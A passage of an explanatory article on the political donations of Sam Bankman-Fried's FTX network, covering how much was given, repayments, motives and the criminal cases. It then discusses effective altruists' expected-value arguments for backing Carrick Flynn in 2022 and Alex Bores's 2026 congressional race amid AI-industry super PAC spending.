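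Roll Call, which covers Congress, took its $71 million figure from FEC filings. That total includes $39.9 million from Bankman-Fried and at least $23.7 million from Salame, which leaves about $7 million for Singh and the others. The filings do not cover gifts to state campaigns, ballot measures or groups that do not report to the FEC. Those gifts probably account for much of the gap between $71 million and the two larger totals, but neither the lawyers nor the prosecutors have published a list that would show whether they do.

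Prosecutors took the $100 million figure from the spreadsheet and valued the 300 unlawful contributions only in the tens of millions, though Newsday's report described $100 million as the cost of those 300. The difference makes sense because Bankman-Fried gave many of his largest gifts in his own name to super PACs. The headline of Cohen (2023), *Bankman-Fried used $100 million in stolen FTX funds for political donations*, also went a little further than the August indictment, in which prosecutors wrote that he used customers' money "to help fund" contributions of that size. He may have paid for some of them with other money.

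Recovering the money proved difficult. Schwartz reported that one in three members of Congress had received direct donations from FTX executives. By February 2023 the team running FTX's bankruptcy had asked candidates, committees and charities to repay what they had received, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023). The Justice Department also made requests, so recipients might receive both.

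Balint's campaign shows how small the repayments could be. In April 2023 the Justice Department asked it to hand over $2,900 that Bankman-Fried had given, and it did. VTDigger counted at least $26,100 more in direct gifts from his associates. The campaign said it had set aside any money that might be connected to the case but would not say how much. In New Hampshire, all four Democratic members of Congress had received $2,900 from Singh, and NHJournal reported during the trial that they still appeared to hold FTX money. There is no reliable total for what recipients returned.

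The candidates Protect Our Future supported also could not return most of the money it raised, because the PAC had already spent it and they had never held it.

### Pandemics, cryptocurrency or both

Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried gave to candidates to win favourable regulation for FTX, while his associates said he wanted to prevent pandemics. Some of the evidence for each motive comes from private messages, which are more credible than public statements because the writers were not trying to impress voters.

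The clearest message about cryptocurrency came from Salame, who told a confidant that the donations were meant "to weed out anti crypto dems for pro crypto dems" and to do the same among Republicans. This is good evidence about the money that went through Salame, and it is consistent with Bankman-Fried's gift to GMI PAC, but it does not explain why Protect Our Future chose Flynn, a specialist in pandemic policy.

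After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper, in messages that the technology writer Molly White reproduced, that his public calls for good regulation were "just PR". Piper also asked whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front. He agreed, but added that this was not all of it. He was writing after his business had failed, and the remark was about ethics in general, but it is a reason to discount what he said in public about his motives.

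The messages about Balint are mixed evidence on whether pandemic prevention was only a cover story. Sadowsky told Singh that Balint had "been good on pandemics" and had put material about them on her website, while Gray had said she would do nothing. If it was a cover story, he had no reason to tell a colleague this in private. But he also wrote that the winner was likely to become a senator one day, and that the money was meant "to get on her good side." A senator's goodwill could help with a pandemic bill, a cryptocurrency bill or both.

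In February 2023 prosecutors wrote that Bankman-Fried acted "at least in part" to improve his standing and win over candidates who could help FTX or his "personal agenda", which could include pandemic prevention. They did not claim that cryptocurrency was his only motive. He most likely had both aims, with pandemics mattering most in the choice of Flynn and cryptocurrency in the gifts to GMI PAC and through Salame. Neither aim would have made it lawful to use customers' money for donations.

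### The cases since the verdict

Singh pleaded guilty to six charges in February 2023, including a campaign-finance conspiracy. He faced up to 75 years in prison, but Kaplan sentenced him to time served in October 2024, after prosecutors praised his cooperation. Salame, who did not cooperate, pleaded guilty in September 2023 to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Kaplan sentenced him to seven and a half years in prison in May 2024.

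Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in March 2024 and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. In April 2026 he denied Bankman-Fried's motion for a new trial. On 12 June 2026 three appeals judges unanimously upheld the conviction. Judge Barrington Parker wrote that Bankman-Fried had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank", spending customers' funds on "real estate, political contributions, and investments" (quoted in Reuters, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, 2026). No court has come closer to ruling on the source of the political money, but the judges were reviewing a fraud conviction and did not examine individual donations.

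Bankman-Fried had argued that FTX was solvent all along and had only run short of cash. Some of its investments did later rise in value and helped to repay customers. This did not help him because, as White explained in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, a person who obtains money by lying commits fraud even if he does not intend the victim to lose any. By the same reasoning, repaying customers later would not make the donations legitimate.

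Bankman-Fried could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon that would take effect after his sentence ends, which would restore rights such as voting but not release him early. Trump has previously been reluctant to pardon him.

One campaign-finance case is still pending. Prosecutors accuse Michelle Bond, a cryptocurrency lobbyist who ran for Congress as a Republican, of plotting with Salame, her husband, to take illegal campaign money from FTX. A judge has moved her trial from November 2026 to spring 2027, according to Law360's *FTX Exec's Wife Headed For Spring Campaign Finance Trial*.

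## The case for donating to Flynn, and the lessons drawn afterwards

Many donors to Flynn's own campaign were effective altruists. Zach Stein-Perlman, an Effective Altruism Forum user who followed elections closely, estimated that they gave about $900,000. The best-known appeal was Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention* (2022), posted on the Forum in February. Snyder-Beattie led biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He was also a close friend of Flynn's.

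### The estimate

Snyder-Beattie argued from expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. The Biden administration wanted $65 billion for pandemic prevention, and Congress had funded almost none of it. Snyder-Beattie supposed that having Flynn in the House would raise the chance of eventually passing something as valuable by 1 in 500, which is worth $130 million of spending in expectation.

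Snyder-Beattie then estimated how much donations could help Flynn win. Candidates spend much of their time phoning people for money. He thought that reaching a $1 million target immediately would free at least 250 hours of Flynn's time, which would add more than two percentage points to Flynn's chance of winning. At a rate of two points per $1 million, a whole victory would cost $50 million, so donating made sense if Flynn's victory would do more good than $50 million of other donations. On the same figures, one maximum primary gift of $2,900 had about a 1-in-17,000 chance of deciding the race.

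Snyder-Beattie thought the $50 million threshold was easy to meet, because Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before, 100,000 times as much. But one of 435 House members controls very little of that spending, so the pandemic plan is a better test, and its result is close. The plan's value of $130 million is 2.6 times the threshold. However, Snyder-Beattie conceded in a footnote that the last dollars of a huge pandemic budget do less good than the first, which he allowed could reduce the value by up to a factor of ten. The full reduction would leave $13 million, about a quarter of the threshold.

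In terms of probability, Flynn needed to improve the plan's chances by only 1 in 1,300 to justify the donations with no discount, or by 1 in 130 with the full discount. Snyder-Beattie's guess of 1 in 500 lies between these figures, so the plan alone may or may not have justified the donations.

Flynn might also have improved other bills or risen to a more powerful job. Supporters' estimates for this were even looser. One post put his chance of becoming president at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, partly because it said five of 45 presidents had gone to Yale Law School, when only two had and the other three had been Yale undergraduates.

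### Testing the inputs

Forum users disagreed widely about Flynn's chances of winning. Stein-Perlman's instinct was about 5%, because Flynn was unknown in the district, had never held office and faced rivals endorsed by state officials. Another user said 40%. Seven people entered forecasts in an online poll, all between 32% and 44%. The optimists pointed to Flynn's early fundraising, his life story, his launch video and his roughly 10,000 Twitter followers. His two-to-one loss to the kind of rival Stein-Perlman had described is evidence for the lower figures, though one defeat cannot prove that 35% was wrong.

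The case for donating depended less on Flynn's overall chance of winning than on how much money could raise it. After the primary, Nathan Young, a Forum user, estimated this for the large donors. He assumed that $13 million had raised Flynn's chance of winning the primary from 5% to 30%, and that Flynn would then have had an 80% chance in November. On those assumptions, the cost was $65 million per expected seat, and Young thought the bet was worth making again. Ryan Carey, an early supporter of the campaign, replied that the size of the defeat implied a primary chance closer to 10% than 30%. Using 10% and keeping Young's other assumptions raises the cost to $325 million per expected seat.

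A later Forum post, which argued that effective altruists should not seek direct political power, criticized the estimate of what Flynn could do in office. Forecasters gave Republicans an 87% chance of taking the House in November, which they did, and a first-term member of the minority party has little influence. Only 14 of the 101 new members in the last full Congress had been the main sponsor of a bill that passed. Flynn would also have arrived in January 2023, too late for most of that year's budget negotiations. The post identified the Senate as the most likely obstacle, because House members have no vote there and 41 of the 100 senators can use the filibuster to block most bills.

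These points count heavily against quick success, but Snyder-Beattie had written that most of Flynn's impact would come years later. Some budget bills are also exempt from the filibuster, including the large spending bill that Manchin blocked, but passing bills this way generally requires one party to hold both chambers and the presidency, which is rare. A 1-in-500 improvement is possible under those conditions, but nobody in the debate had a way to know whether the figure was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

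Protect Our Future's millions weakened the case for small gifts. Aaron Gertler, a former Forum moderator who gave $5,800 before the PAC began spending, later wrote that he might not have donated had he known it would. Direct contributions still had some advantages over super PAC spending, because a campaign can use them to pay staff, buy television time at lower rates and show its candidate speaking. Stein-Perlman guessed that a dollar given to the campaign was worth less than two spent by a super PAC. If he was right, $900,000 in direct contributions could not have changed much in a race where outside groups had spent $13.3 million on the same side.

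Research on early money encouraged donors more than it should have. In 2017 the political scientist Adam Bonica found that the candidate who raised the most early money usually won a contested primary. Early money keeps candidates from dropping out and attracts support from party organisations. But donors also prefer likely winners, so good prospects attract money too. One Forum user estimated from Bonica's chart that Flynn had about an 85% chance of winning, based on his having roughly 90% of all the money in the race, including outside spending. But Bonica had studied money that candidates raised, which is partly a sign of how many people support them. Flynn's money came mostly from one man, so it was a much weaker sign of support.

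### Why so few people objected

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, had warned in February that readers would not hear the case against Flynn. In a comment on *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention*, he wrote that critics would be "pretty severely socially punished" by community leaders. He thought the post read like marketing. It presented Flynn's childhood poverty, which might move voters but was weak evidence of his fitness for office, alongside relevant evidence such as what he was like to work with. Habryka wanted endorsements to separate whether a candidate looked good to effective altruists from whether he looked good to everybody else.

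Carey had prompted part of this with a comment asking people to think twice before posting about the race, since local media could pick up anything they said. He later explained that he was asking for basic political sensitivity and did not mind disagreement. Habryka had also doubted the claim that Flynn had potentially saved thousands of lives. Snyder-Beattie went through documents with Habryka and reported that they both found enough support for the claim.

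Habryka's prediction was at least partly right. After the vote, a donor who had also phoned voters for the campaign listed concerns he had kept to himself for fear of hurting Flynn. The press coverage had been mostly hostile from the start, and few donors or volunteers came from outside the movement. A late Forum appeal for volunteers cited a poll with Flynn four points behind, but left out that 26% of those polled viewed him unfavourably, compared with 7% for Salinas.

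Gertler doubted that well-argued criticism would have done the critic much harm, and another user recalled that opponents of the campaign had been loud. Both may be right. Stein-Perlman had criticised the campaign openly and kept his standing, though he noticed that readers voted down some sound sceptical comments. The donor who stayed silent was more worried about handing material to the press than about being punished, and he assumed that other people had good reasons for saying nothing. Silence of this kind is harder to fix than intimidation, because when some people say nothing, others think it reasonable to do the same.

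One error that persisted in this climate was a misreading of a betting market that gave Flynn and Salinas each about a 50% chance of winning. Supporters took these odds to mean that the vote would be close and that a little more help could decide it. Daniel Eth, another donor, pointed out that the odds were equally consistent with a lopsided race whose winner nobody could predict, in which a few extra votes would not matter.

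### What donors and critics concluded

Eth drew the most optimistic lessons. Flynn had come second of nine despite few local allies and little experience as a politician, and a future candidate could avoid both problems by holding local office first. Eth guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a one-in-five chance of getting into Congress if they devoted themselves to their communities and learned to campaign. He also thought the information from the race might be worth more than it cost.

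The advice about local office was sound, but the rest went beyond the evidence. Flynn finished second with half the winner's vote after record spending, which is weak evidence of how an ordinary member of the movement would do. Another commenter found much the same lessons in ten minutes of searching online for tips on running for Congress. A third reader thought Eth undersold his best point. Local experience teaches a politician how committees work and whom to call when a problem comes up, so voters who ask for it are judging more than appearances.

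The post against seeking direct power argued that effective altruists should not run for office. Only about 3% of effective altruists identified as right-wing, and nearly all of the movement's members lived where only a Democrat could win, so their candidates would become a faction of the Democratic Party. Their election opponents would have a reason to attack the movement, and Republicans would become less willing to help, although most laws need votes from both parties. Since few people oppose pandemic prevention, the post argued that it would be better to persuade politicians already in office and work on their staffs.

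Carol Greenough, the local Democratic organiser who had criticised the advertisements against Salinas, reached a similar view from her experience of lobbying, mostly at state level, where she had found committee chairs far more useful than newcomers. Flynn's campaign had received about 450 contributions from outside Oregon, and she thought the same money would have done more for pandemic policy if the donors had used it to approach Salinas. That autumn she asked Forum readers to support Salinas in the general election, and they voted the post down to minus 34. Greenough pointed out in a follow-up that Flynn had donated to Salinas.

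The weakness in both arguments is that the Bankman-Frieds had turned to elections only after their lobbying stalled. Lobbying and elections can also go together. A commenter from Guarding Against Pandemics said the group was already building relationships with experienced politicians outside the movement. Still, Greenough's proposal would have cost little and left a future member of Congress on better terms with the people she was hearing from, while spending $940,000 on attacking her made those relations worse.

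### What changed after FTX collapsed

Eth had also concluded that the race did little harm to the movement's reputation. Opponents attacked Flynn over cryptocurrency and ignored his veganism, his work on AI and his ties to EA, but according to the critical post, cryptocurrency was simply the easier target. Eth's conclusion looked weaker within five months. In October, before FTX collapsed, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) opened a critical account of the movement with Flynn and the $11 million behind him.

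FTX's collapse then linked effective altruism to a fraud. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement and had been an unpaid adviser to Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. Opponents still made the connection. In November 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a network of effective altruist billionaires and named Bankman-Fried among its backers, according to Fortune (2025). Eth had measured the damage over the Flynn campaign alone, but most of it came later, through Bankman-Fried.

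Relying on one donor also turned out to be a different kind of mistake from the one people discussed in May 2022, when they treated it as a matter of appearances. One commenter did warn that criticism of Bankman-Fried might for years follow the candidates he funded. Young's calculation treated the $13 million as money that Bankman-Fried was free to gamble. If much of it belonged to FTX's customers, they bore the loss without having agreed to the bet, and no information gained from the race could justify that.

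Jeff Kaufman, who had donated to Flynn, wrote in *Coming around to political donations* that his main lesson from the defeat was to check early whether voters respond to a candidate. Earlier success in a local election is a good sign that they do. He applied this test to Alex Bores in late 2025.

### Alex Bores in New York

Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires developers of the largest AI models to follow safety plans and report serious incidents. On 20 October 2025 he announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) appeared the same day, with a much more explicit estimate than Flynn's donors had used:

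- Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.
- He assumed that $300 of advertising would win one vote. An extra $300,000 would then win 1,000 votes and add 1.6 points to Bores's chance of victory, or about $190,000 per point.
- Money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because a strong start attracts endorsements.
- He took off 10% because a well-funded Bores might provoke more spending by his opponents. The result was $85,000 per point.

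Neyman also estimated that electing Bores would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 5,000. He multiplied guesses about how much wise government matters (5%), Congress's share of that (10%) and Bores's effect on Congress (2%), then doubled the result to account for jobs Bores might hold later.

In *Epistemic Spot Check* (2025), Michael Dickens rebuilt the first part of the model with a range for most inputs. He found it reasonable but less certain than Neyman had suggested, with a 50% interval of $36,000 to $380,000 per point. The input that mattered most was the cost of a vote, which Neyman had based largely on figures that experts mentioned casually. Dickens also thought the 10% discount for provoked spending was too low. He did not test the 1-in-5,000 figure, which is at least as speculative as Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 500.

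The handling of uncertainty had improved more than the data. Neyman put Bores's chance at only 20%, warned donors that they might feel burned by a loss, described the possible harm to their careers and asked for arguments against giving. By April 2026, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, he had raised the chance to 30% but lowered his estimate of a donation's value, because outside groups had spent so much that each further dollar did less, as in Oregon. He now estimated that $3,500 would buy about five votes and a little over 0.01 points, or up to $350,000 per point.

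Most of that outside money came from groups fighting over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed Bores through an affiliate called Think Big. Groups backed by the AI company Anthropic supported him. City & State (2026) cited a Politico tally of roughly $8 million against Bores and $18 million for him, some of it from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* attributed about $13 million to the main pro-regulation network, Public First. Adding only that $13 million to the $8 million gives the lower total of about $21 million.

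Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, supported. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported the results with 85% of votes counted.

| | Flynn, 2022 | Bores, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elected office before | None | State assemblyman |
| Outside spending on his side | $13.3 million | About $18 million |
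| Main source of it | Bankman-Fried | Anthropic-backed groups |
| Main outside opposition | $1.4 million from BOLD PAC for Salinas | About $8 million against Bores |
| Donors' early estimate per point | $500,000 | $85,000 |
| Share of vote | 18%, to the winner's 37% | 35%, to the winner's 39% |

The much smaller margin fits the lesson about experience, though two races cannot establish it. Four points is about 3,600 votes at the turnout of 90,000 that Neyman expected, so even this race was not close in the sense his model required. Bores also had more individual donors with a professional interest in his subject. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 56 contributions from Anthropic employees and 21 from employees of OpenAI, whose president was funding the other side.

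Opponents used both old associations against Bores. In March, Think Big sent voters a mailer claiming that "Bankman-Fried's buddies" were bankrolling him and that he had received over $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's political network. State filings confirm the sum, according to TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores*. The money dated from Bores's first Assembly race in 2022, when Gabe Bankman-Fried co-hosted a fundraiser for him, as The Intercept reported at the time. Nguyen (2026), in The Verge, reported that a spokesman for Leading the Future accused Anthropic and effective altruists of buying Bores.

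It is unclear whether these attacks lost Bores votes. Neyman thought in April that Leading the Future's campaign had helped Bores by bringing him national coverage as the man AI billionaires wanted to stop. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would take no cues from either AI company, Fortune (2026) reported.
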